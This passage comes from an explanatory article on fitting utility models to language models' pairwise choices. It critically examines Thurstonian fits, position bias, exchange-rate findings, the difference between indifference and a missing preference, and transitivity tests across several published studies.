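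Write μ(x) for the mean of outcome x's curve and σ²(x) for its variance, which measures how spread out the curve is. If the draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μ(x) − μ(y) and its variance is σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mean and a variance for every outcome, which makes 1,000 numbers for each model.

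The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each outcome a single score θ and sets

P(x ≻ y) = e^θ(x) / (e^θ(x) + e^θ(y)).

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, treat Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model as members of one family. In both, a fixed S-shaped curve converts the difference between two outcomes' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other. Thurstone's curve comes from the normal distribution, and Bradley and Terry's is the logistic function. The curves are so similar that the choice between them rarely matters much. Chess ratings use the same idea, with players in place of outcomes. The family includes Thurstone's model only when every outcome has the same variance. Mazeika and colleagues used a more flexible version that lets the variance differ between outcomes.

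To fit such a model, Makur and Singh minimise a quantity called the negative log-likelihood. If a chooser picked x over y with observed frequency f, and the model predicts a probability p, that pair contributes

−[ f log p + (1 − f) log(1 − p) ].

Each pair's contribution is smallest when p equals f, and it grows quickly when the model is confident and wrong. A computer adjusts the scores to minimize the total over all the pairs. The pairs also have to link all the outcomes, directly or through others. If a researcher compared foods only with foods and policies only with policies, the answers would not determine how the foods' scores compare with the policies' scores.

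The zero and unit of the fitted utilities are arbitrary, as they are for von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But the spacing reflects how consistently the model picks one outcome over another, rather than which gambles it would accept. If a model picked $11 over $10 every time, the fit would put a wide gap between them, even though they differ by only $1.

### A worked example

Suppose the utilities of three outcomes, A, B and C, each have variance 1/2, so the variances of any two add up to 1. The model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Since Φ(0.84) is about 0.80, A's mean utility is about 0.84 above B's. Since Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, B's is about 0.25 above C's. A's is therefore about 1.09 above C's, and Φ(1.09) is about 0.86, so the model should pick A over C about 86% of the time.

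Bradley–Terry gives nearly the same answer. The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over C. Multiplying them gives 6 to 1 for A over C, which is also about 86%.

Now suppose the model picks A over C only 55% of the time. The fit is then poor, and a different S-shaped curve wouldn't improve it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) explains that any utility model that adds the same kind of independent noise to every score must predict a frequency for A over C at least as high as the larger of the other two, which here is 80%. Giving each outcome its own variance loosens this requirement. If C is much noisier than A and B, the predicted frequency can fall almost to 60%, but no choice of variances brings it down to 55%.

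Held-out accuracy, the measure that Mazeika and colleagues report, would not detect this error. To calculate it, they turn each frequency into a yes-or-no label according to whether it is above or below one half. The observed 55% and the predicted 86% both become "prefers A", so the prediction counts as correct. By the log-likelihood measure, where lower is better, the same prediction scores 0.98 on this pair, which is worse than the 0.69 a model would score by predicting 50% for everything.

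One triple like this would prove little. With 20 answers per pair, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for an observed 80% and about 11 for an observed 60%, so chance could account for much of the conflict. Many such triples would be less likely to be due to chance. In seven models with downloadable weights, Chawla and colleagues found conflicts of this kind well beyond what sampling noise would produce.

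### What the fits found

For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out choices. When Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on simulated answers that were randomly "A" or "B", the fitted utilities predicted 50.3%. They also measured average confidence, the share of answers that went to whichever outcome the model picked more often. GPT-4o's was 90.3%, against 58.7% for the random answers. The random figure is above 50% because 20 random answers to the same comparison seldom split ten and ten.

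Models with more general ability had better fits. Mazeika and colleagues measured ability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Across the models, MMLU accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with held-out accuracy and 0.87 with average confidence. Preference cycles were rarer in more able models, with a correlation of −0.79 between MMLU accuracy and the logarithm of the cycle rate. GPT-4o's cycle rate works out at about 2.5%, which is higher than the under 1% the researchers give for the largest models but far lower than the rate of about 33% for random answers.

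These correlations don't show what produces the better fits. The more capable models were usually also larger, newer and better trained to follow instructions, and comparing 23 models from a handful of developers isn't enough to separate these influences. A weak model may also have answered erratically because it didn't understand the question.

The good fits hold up on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven of these models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, though they could not afford to test the most capable models available. Across 28 fits, one for each model on each of four lists of outcomes, mean held-out accuracy was 0.944 and the lowest was 0.889. A high score also no longer requires an especially large model. Qwen3.5 9B, the smallest model whose size they give, averaged 0.936,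 slightly above DeepSeek V3.2's 0.934.

However, their lists were easier to rank. In three of the four, every outcome was that some number of people or animals is saved, and the groups differed by religion, nationality or species. Accuracy was highest for religion, at 0.986, where the numbers saved ran from 1 to 1,000. It was lowest for political policies, at 0.921, where there was no number that made the answer obvious. The policy result is probably the best guide to how these models would do on a varied list like the original one.

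### Utilities inside the network

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. When a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave a model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the outcome's mean utility and variance. They checked how well the probe's predictions accounted for the model's choices.

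The probe did little better than chance on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model compared. On larger models, its accuracy approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the choices, and was generally higher with activations from later layers. So in the larger models, the activations for a single outcome contain information about how the model will rank that outcome against others, before any alternative is presented.

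Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally. The result also fits a weaker reading. The activations for any text probably reflect how pleasant or harmful the described event is, and a probe could use that information to predict choices even if the network didn't use it to choose. Researchers could test this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the choices change too.

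### Do different models have the same utilities?

The more capable models also had more similar utilities, including across developers. Mazeika and colleagues measured this by treating each model's 500 utilities as a vector and calculating how closely the vectors of different models aligned. They suggest that the models became more similar because they learned from overlapping text.

Part of this trend would appear even if the models' underlying preferences had been equally similar all along. When a model answers almost at random, its fitted utilities are mostly noise, so they correlate only weakly with those of other models. As answers become more consistent, any preferences the models share become easier to detect. The similarity among the strongest models is real, but the trend may overstate how much their preferences changed. To separate noise from real change, a researcher could fit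 utilities to each half of a model's answers and check how well the two fits agree.

Comparing utilities across models can also mislead, because two models could assign different utilities only because they have different beliefs. The prompts describe news about the world without saying what the world was like before. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured. It might assign a low utility to the statement that cancer has been cured, because the statement would contain no good news. The researchers say they saw little distortion of this kind in practice.

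### What a good fit establishes

A held-out accuracy of 92% is strong evidence that a model's choices aren't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the model has a complete and consistent ranking, because most random pairs from a varied list are easy, like the kayak and the asteroid, where almost any chooser with stable tendencies will pick the kayak.

Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes, always picks the higher-ranked of two that are more than 40 places apart, and otherwise picks at random. About 15% of all pairs are 40 or fewer places apart, and the model would go against the ranking in about half of those, so the ranking would predict about 92% of its choices. A model that orders close neighbours perfectly but has a few serious contradictions elsewhere could get the same score, so the percentage alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

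Fitting a model also doesn't test it, because a computer will find the best available utilities for any set of answers, including answers that no utility function could produce. Makur and Singh therefore propose a separate test, which measures how far the observed frequencies are from the closest ones the model allows and checks whether sampling noise could explain the distance. A model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail such a test.

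The ranking also comes from one format, a forced choice between two short descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues varied the prompts within this format by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the question, replacing "A" and "B" with other labels, and placing the question after a long software engineering task. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from all these versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on superficial features of the prompt. The checks don't cover longer conversations about the same outcomes, or decisions with consequences.

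Changing the role has a much larger effect. The researchers told a model that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its answers. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same network can produce very different rankings depending on a sentence at the start of the prompt. When the prompt assigns no role, the fit describes the assistant character that the developer trained the model to play by default.

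A good fit supports only the claim that, in this role and format, a single ranking predicts most of the model's choices among these outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in the models, and they use the utilities to calculate, for example, how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another. Those conclusions need more support than the fit provides. Zhou and Ackerman, whose fits were just as good, stress that a ranking doesn't show that the model is motivated to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

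### Choices open to a tester

A tester repeating the experiment first has to choose the outcomes. A varied list supports broader conclusions, but it contains many easy pairs, and different models may interpret its outcomes differently. A narrow list is easier to interpret and can include comparisons with known answers. Zhou and Ackerman, for instance, could check that saving more members of the same group nearly always got a higher utility. This regularity helps test the procedure, but it also makes a high score easier to achieve. It makes sense to use a varied list and report accuracy separately for pairs that are close in the ranking. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies a similar idea to cycles, checking triples of outcomes that are adjacent in the fitted ranking, where cycles are most likely.

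The size of the list affects which pairs it is practical to ask about. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten answers each, or 102,960 queries. Asking about every pair lets a researcher check any triple for cycles afterwards. Choosing pairs adaptively takes far fewer queries for a long list, but it leaves most triples with at least one pair missing.

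The number of answers needed per pair depends on what the tester wants to know. Mazeika and colleagues found that twenty were enough to estimate utilities and that taking more made little difference. Each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs, so errors in single pairs tended to average out. Twenty answers are too few to tell whether a model picks an outcome 86% or 70% of the time. Makur and Singh show that when a researcher asks about every pair, the smallest average misfit that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of outcomes and k the number of answers per pair. Halving it with the same outcomes takes four times as many answers per pair. For a fixed total number of answers, covering more pairs is better for producing a ranking, and repeating each pair more often is better for testing the noise model.

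Reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from the network gives exact frequencies from one query in each order, without repeats. It can also distinguish 97% from 99.9%, which 20 samples can't do. However, it isn't an option for models that reason before answering, or where the provider hides the probabilities. Temperature 0, which Zhou and Ackerman used, is the least informative option, because the model gives one fixed answer in each order and a pair can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. The fit can still recover a ranking from many such results, but they provide much less information about the size of the gaps in utility.

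Testers also need a rule for handling refusals. Zhou and Ackerman counted each unusable answer as half a vote for each outcome. This keeps every pair in the data, but a model that declines to compare two groups of people then looks the same as one that finds them equally good. A tester should at least report how often the model gave unusable answers.

Giving each outcome its own variance allows for the possibility that a model is more erratic about some subjects than others. It also doubles the number of parameters and makes contradictions easier to fit, as in the example, where the lowest possible frequency fell from 80% to 60%. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a stricter model that fixes every variance at 1. Fitting both versions and comparing them on held-out pairs would show whether separate variances improve predictions.

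Finally, the tester needs a baseline to compare the score with. Random answers are very easy to beat, so a better baseline would be a simple rule, such as preferring whichever outcome saves more lives, or the utilities of a different model. If another model's utilities predicted GPT-4o's choices almost as well as GPT-4o's own did, the fit would mostly reflect opinions that the models share. When comparing models, the tester can also describe the same starting situation in every prompt, so that differences in belief are less likely to be mistaken for differences in preference. The added description may itself change the answers, so it is worth running the questions both with and without it.

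## Telling indifference from the absence of a preference

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to receive $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever of the two came first. Pooling the two orders turns these answers into an even split, which the researchers read as indifference. At least three kinds of chooser would answer this way:

- An indifferent chooser finds the car and the money equally good, and answers "A" because it has to answer something.
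- A chooser with a preferential gap doesn't find either one better, but doesn't find them equally good either.
- A chooser with only a habit has no preference about cars or money at all. It answers "A" because its training made that letter likely.

A missing preference violates completeness and indifference doesn't, so recording a missing preference as indifference hides a violation. If the model's answers come only from habit, the fitted utilities reflect the question format rather than the model's values.

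### Does a position habit express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues think that a model that answers "A" in both orders can be expressing indifference. Their questions gave the models no way to call two outcomes equal, and always answering "A" is one way to avoid favouring either. In support, they changed the sum of money in the choice between money and a car. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. They also fitted utilities to many models' answers with and without pooling the two orders, and pooling markedly improved held-out accuracy. In small samples of pairs on which the models were undecided, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B".

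The result at $10,000 rules out a pure habit, because a chooser that could only answer "A" would have kept doing so. It doesn't rule out the absence of a preference, since someone who can't say whether a car is better than $3,000 may have no trouble choosing $10,000 over the car. The better held-out accuracy doesn't separate indifference from the absence of a preference either, because averaging over both orders cancels a push towards the first option whatever causes it.

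The study's treatment of completeness is also in tension with how it fits utilities. Mazeika and colleagues take a model's growing decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are becoming more complete. But if an even split means indifference, a decisive model's preferences are no more complete than an undecided one's. If an even split can mean that a preference is missing, the study shouldn't treat it as a tie when fitting utilities.

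A position habit can also hide a real preference. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three small models which of two colours was best for a child's room and which of two job candidates was stronger. They sorted the models' preferences by comparing answers at temperatures of 0 and 1:

- A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0, and picks it more than half the time at temperature 1.
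- It is fragile if position decides the answer at temperature 0, but one option wins more than half of the pooled answers at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if position decides at temperature 0 and the pooled answers at temperature 1 split evenly.

The colour experiment used 12 pairs, one for each model at each of four levels of quality, with 50 answers in each order. At temperature 0, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time for every pair. The researchers had picked pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so this doesn't show how common choosing by position is. A tester working only at temperature 0 would have recorded all 12 pairs as ties, but at temperature 1 the models showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in 8 of them.

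Yin and colleagues use a small example to show how noise can reveal a preference hidden by the order of the options. Suppose one option has a utility of 5, the other has 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a boost of 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction is added to the first option's utility, the better option wins 62.5% of the time, averaged over both orders.

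In this study, the models also tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. A fixed answer for ties would not easily explain this pattern, though the study tested different models from those in Mazeika and colleagues' example. The scheme also has no category for preferential gaps. The four colour pairs that stayed close to even could be cases of indifference, gaps, or preferences too weak to detect with 100 answers.

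An option's position can affect a model's choice even when one answer is correct, and indifference can't explain that. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models lists of up to 160 candidates, with the correct answers spread evenly through them. As the lists grew, the models chose candidates near the front more often. This still happened when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the effect came from position rather than a preference for low numbers.

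Position bias is not large on every task. *CCD-Bench* (2025), which had 17 models choose among ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas, found negligible position bias overall. But that result pools all 17 models, so opposite biases like those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could partly cancel out. A tester needs to measure position bias separately for each model, on the questions the test will use.

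### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results from fitted utilities are exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes in which some number of people from a given country is saved from a terminal illness. For each country X, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

They then calculated how many people in one country had the same utility as one person in another. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for the life of 1 atheist.

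These ratios depend on both how a model ranks countries and how strongly it responds to the number of people saved. Suppose both countries have the same slope, a, and saving one Japanese person has a utility 0.69 higher than saving one American. If the variances add up to 1, as in the earlier worked example, the model picks the Japanese person about three times in four. The exchange rate is e^(0.69/a). With a slope of 1, that is 2 American lives to 1 Japanese life, but with a slope of 0.3 it is 10 to 1. A moderate preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the number of people saved has little effect on the model's utilities.

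The wording of the question also has a large effect. One reader reran the released code with each option also stating that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. Both preferences kept the same direction. A co-author of the study replied that the original prompts deliberately asked about two pieces of news, not about a choice between saving one group or the other, and that letting the model reason first also brought the rates much closer to 1.

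Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer, read the original chart as showing that GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life at about 20 American ones, then repeated the experiment on newer models with groups defined by race, sex and immigration status. Most of the models still produced unequal rates, so the pattern isn't unique to GPT-4o. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to equality across both race and sex. But the models were still forced to choose, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would rank these groups if they didn't have to.

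Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the 11 countries in the original chart, in both directions and three times each, at a temperature of 1, which gave 330 answers for each version of the question. One version had a four-point scale with no midpoint, so every answer had to favour one country's people. The average scores formed a ranking, much as in the original study. The other version had a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

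Khan and colleagues averaged positions on a scale and didn't calculate exchange rates, so their result doesn't correct the 10-to-1 figure. It does show that whether GPT-4o ranks the countries at all depends on which answers it is allowed to give.

### What a neutral answer means

Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct answers like these in response to the question format. This seems right about the size of the exchange rates. But a position habit alone can't explain GPT-4o's forced ranking. Averaging over both directions would then have left every country near 0.50, so something else made GPT-4o favour some countries when it had to choose.

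GPT-4o may give neutral answers because it values the lives equally, or because it has learned that "No preference" is the right answer when a question mentions nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly. For someone deploying the system, the more relevant question format is the one closest to its actual use. A system that sorts patients into a queue has to put somebody first, while a chatbot asked about the value of lives can decline to rank them.

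Later work from Mazeika's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, still uses forced choice. For the *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 which of two countries they would rather see gain influence, and which they trusted more to be a force for good. The models saw each pair in both orders and gave a brief reason before each choice. If the choice changes with the order, each country gets one win. Refusals don't count towards the ranking. The published data label both cases as ties, so a model that declines to compare two countries gets the same label as one that always picks the country listed first. The data also list the winner in each order, so readers can check how many ties come from a habit of picking by position.

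A model that reports "no preference" between two options may be indifferent, or it may lack a preference between them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and offered two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Some models, such as Qwen 3 8B, mostly chose "Depends".

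"Equal Preference" is a reasonable label for indifference, but an answer of "Depends" doesn't show that a preference is missing. A chooser with complete preferences over fully described situations could still need to know who is asking and what the secret is before saying whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. To look for missing preferences, a tester has to describe the outcomes fully enough that "it depends" is no longer a sensible reply.

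Models may also fail to use a neutral answer when it is correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models an incomplete set of preferences and asked them to compare bundles of items. In one set of tests, two models almost never answered "can't decide" when the information didn't settle the comparison, though they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. These models were reasoning about preferences in the prompt, not their own, but the result still makes it risky to infer that a model's preferences are complete from how seldom it picks the neutral option.

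The answer format can also make a model's choices appear to conflict with the values it states. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's stated preferences, an abstract ranking of the 16 values, with a ranking based on its choices in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. They called the second ranking revealed preferences, although the dilemmas were hypothetical. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

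| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither set of questions | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only in the abstract questions | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

Much of this pattern arises because the researchers left out neutral answers when they built the rankings. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removes the weak comparisons and keeps those where the model has a clear preference. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well can leave too few comparisons to rank the values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model gave neutral answers to 95% of them, only six pairs would remain to rank all 16. A correlation near zero is then a sign of missing data, not evidence that the model acts against its stated values.

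### The small-improvement test

A better way to distinguish indifference from a gap is to improve one option slightly and ask again, as in the example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. For the car and the money, the test has four steps:

1. Ask the model to choose between $3,000 and the car many times in each order, at a temperature above 0. Go on only if the pooled answers split about evenly.
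2. Ask it to choose between $3,100 and $3,000, to check that it notices the improvement and prefers it.
3. Ask it to choose between $3,100 and the car.
4. Ask it to choose between $10,000 and the car, to check that a large improvement can change its answer.

The table gives invented results for three choosers, with 100 answers in each order. Each cell shows the total number of times the chooser picked the first-named option, whether it came first or second.

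| Choice | Indifferent | Preferential gap | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 over the car | 75 + 25 = 100 | 75 + 25 = 100 | 75 + 25 = 100 |
| $3,100 over $3,000 | 100 + 98 = 198 | 99 + 98 = 197 | 76 + 25 = 101 |
| $3,100 over the car | 88 + 37 = 125 | 76 + 25 = 101 | 74 + 26 = 100 |
| $10,000 over the car | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 + 99 = 199 | 75 + 24 = 99 |

All three choosers give the same answers at first. The one with only a habit keeps picking the first option three times in four, even when the other is plainly better. The other two take the larger sum of money and take $10,000 over the car, and they differ only when choosing between $3,100 and the car. GPT-4o's answers at $1,000 and $10,000 are like the last row of the table, so they rule out a pure habit but not a gap.

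The 125 in the indifferent column comes from Yin and colleagues' arithmetic. The car and $3,000 each have a utility of 5, the extra $100 adds 0.1, the option listed first gets a boost of 0.2, and noise adds or subtracts up to 0.4. At temperature 0 there would be no noise, so the 0.2 boost would outweigh the 0.1 improvement. The indifferent chooser would still pick whichever option came first, and would look as though it had a gap.

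Sampling at temperature 1 may not solve this problem if the habit is very strong. A model that gives "A" a probability of 99.99% in both orders will probably answer "A" in all 200 samples. The tester then has to read the probabilities directly, if the provider makes them available, or try a larger improvement.

Smaller shifts take more answers to detect. With a position habit like the one in the table, detecting a rise from 50% to 62.5% takes about 180 answers for each of the two comparisons with the car, half in each order. This gives an 80% chance of finding the shift at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,200 answers per comparison. The 20 answers per pair that Mazeika and colleagues collected would be far too few for this test.

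Showing that there was no shift is harder. In the gap column, the share choosing the money rises by half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. This rules out a rise of 12.5 points, but not one of 5. An indifferent chooser that cared only a little about $100 could have produced the same counts. The second step doesn't show how much a model cares about the extra $100, because it may pick $3,100 over $3,000 every time however little it values the difference. A tester who sees no shift should try larger improvements, since an even split that remains after adding $1,000 is much harder to explain as indifference. Improving the car instead of the money also helps, as does repeating the test with other pairs and wordings.

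Asking for ratings would avoid order effects, because the model can rate each option separately. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, found that fine-grained scores reflected changes in qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no decisions. Scores could therefore help with the second step, checking that a model notices a small improvement. But they can't reveal a gap, because any two numbers can be compared. Ratings also don't always agree with direct comparisons. When Khan and colleagues had models judge cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, the two methods gave significantly different results on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

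The same test could help explain GPT-4o's neutral answers about nationality. If it answers "No preference" between saving 100 Americans and saving 100 Japanese people, the tester can raise one of the numbers to 101 and keep the neutral option. A model that values every life equally should then choose the group of 101. A model with a gap in its preferences may still answer "No preference" at 101, but should choose the larger group at some point, perhaps at 1,000. If the model answers "No preference" even between 100 people and a million, it has probably learned to avoid comparing nationalities, and the tester can learn little from its neutral answers about how it values the lives.

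## Checking a ranking for contradictions

A computer can fit a ranking even to choices that contradict each other, so a tester looking for contradictions has to check the choices themselves.

### Counting cycles

The simplest check is to count preference cycles among random triples of outcomes. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle.

A chooser with poor judgement could match that rate. The invented chooser from earlier ranks 500 outcomes, follows its ranking for any two that are more than 40 places apart, and otherwise picks at random. It can produce a cycle only when the middle-ranked outcome of the three is within 40 places of both the others. About 3.5% of random triples meet that condition. A tester who looked only at those triples would find cycles in 25% of them, but the rate across all triples is about 0.9%.

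Close triples are more informative, but noise affects them more. Suppose a model picks x over y 55% of the time, y over z 55% of the time, and x over z 60% of the time. These probabilities fit the ranking x, y, z. With 20 answers per pair, the observed majorities will still form a cycle about 9% of the time. A tester therefore needs to know how many cycles a consistent but noisy chooser would produce.

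### Which choice probabilities a ranking allows

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because people also answer the same question differently on different days. They state which choice probabilities a theory allows, then test whether the observed choices could have come from them. Write P(x, y) for the probability of picking x over y. Three models have been useful for language models:

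- In the single-ranking model, the chooser has one ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair. If P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 0.5, P(x, z) must be too.
- The high-certainty model also has one ranking, but the chooser must follow it at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- In the mixture model, the chooser has several rankings and draws one at random for each question. This requires P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1 for every triple.

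The inequality in the mixture model follows from transitivity. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so it contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 to the left-hand side. Every other ranking contributes 1 or 0. The left-hand side is an average of these contributions, so it can't exceed 1.

A chooser can fit either the single-ranking model or the mixture model without fitting the other. One that always picks x over y, always picks y over z, and splits evenly between x and z fits a single ranking, but its mixture sum is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, above the limit of 1. If the probabilities for those three choices are instead 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.8, which is within the limit, but the majorities form a cycle, so no single ranking fits.

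Both tests require less than the utility models that researchers usually fit. The frequencies in the earlier example, 80% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 55% for A over C, pass both tests, although no utility function with independent noise could produce them. An AI system can therefore be transitive while its choice frequencies contradict the utilities fitted to them.

The number of options in the test also matters. With three options, six of the eight possible patterns of majorities are transitive, so a chooser with arbitrary majorities usually passes. With seven options, only 5,040 of 2,097,152 patterns are transitive, or 0.24%.

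### Tests on gambles and moral choices

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) applied this approach to ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, released in 2023 and 2024. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were versions tuned for chat or instructions. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. In one set, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and each step traded a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance. They wrote the question in six formats and asked about each pair of gambles 20 times per format, ten times in each order.

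The researchers tested two transitivity models, the single-ranking model and the mixture model, for each AI model, set and format. For each test, they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support the transitivity model and an alternative that allows any choice probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model. Seven of the 11 came from one small AI model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from the format that wrote probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

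All 11 failures came from chat or instruction-tuned models. Song and colleagues suggest that the tuning may have caused them, but a simpler possibility is that the base models passed without having any preferences among the gambles. A model that always picks the first gamble, or picks at random, ends up near 50% on every pair once the two orders are pooled. The mixture sum is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, well within the limit. Consistent with this, the mixture model fitted the base models best. Before counting a pass as evidence of a ranking, a tester should check that the model distinguishes between the options.

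*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), a newer study also from the University of Missouri, found much less transitivity. The researchers showed five models pairs of short scenes and asked which was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. One pair set a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike against a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats. The researchers turned reasoning off and read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output. They used six groups of scenes, from the most to the least severe, and presented each group in two orders, which made 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

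No AI system satisfied any of the three transitivity models in all 12 sets. Across the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking, 13 fitted a mixture and 8 met the 90% standard. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and meeting the 90% standard in 6. DeepSeek V3.2 fitted a single ranking in 9 sets but never met the 90% standard.

Thirty-six out of 60 is 60%, far more than the 0.24% expected from arbitrary majorities, so the models' choices had a lot of structure. But much of that structure depended on the order of the scenes. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and group of scenes, and the ranking or the violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one group, Grok judged deliberately running over a squirrel to be the worst of the seven acts in one order and the second-least bad in the other.

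When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and their rankings were almost identical. Gemini 2.5 Flash fitted a mixture after averaging, though none of its 12 sets did individually. Averaging favours the mixture model because the average of sets that fit it must also fit it, and the average of sets that don't fit it sometimes can. For the single-ranking model, averaging can create or destroy transitivity.

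Averaging over the two orders of the same question is easier to justify than averaging over different scenes. The order has no moral relevance, and averaging cancels out a tendency to choose an option because of its position. But someone might reasonably think cruelty worse than unfairness in one scene and not in another. A useful further test would pool the two orders but keep the six groups of scenes separate.

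Failing such a test may not mean the models are less coherent than people. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered well-known experiments on human choice and argued that there was no clear evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals, because researchers hadn't handled noise properly.

### The value-ladder study

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) looks for contradictions by improving one option in small steps. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved A to the original, it should also prefer the improved A to B.

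*Incoherent Values?* takes outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and builds a seven-step ladder around each one. The original outcome sits on the fourth step, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. The slides show a ladder built around "A human is happy for ten minutes." The bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

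Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked all 146. Ajayi and colleagues kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 agreed with the intended order in at least 95% of paired comparisons and could recover that order from a shuffled list. They also asked GPT-5.5 whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders clearly passed this check, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. They didn't exclude ladders for being inconclusive, so some steps may change other properties too. After all three checks, 100 ladders remained.

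The researchers then ran two tests on 16 model configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. In the first test, models compared the steps of a ladder with each other. They picked the better step 97.3% of the time on average. (This figure leaves out the one base model, GLM-4.5 Base.)

In the second test, models compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. Every pair got 20 trials, ten in each order, at a temperature of 0. This gave each model 3,000 curves, one for each combination of the 100 ladders and 30 alternatives. Each curve has seven numbers showing how often the model picked each step over the alternative, and it passes if it never falls from one step to the next. On average only 59.5% passed, ranging from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

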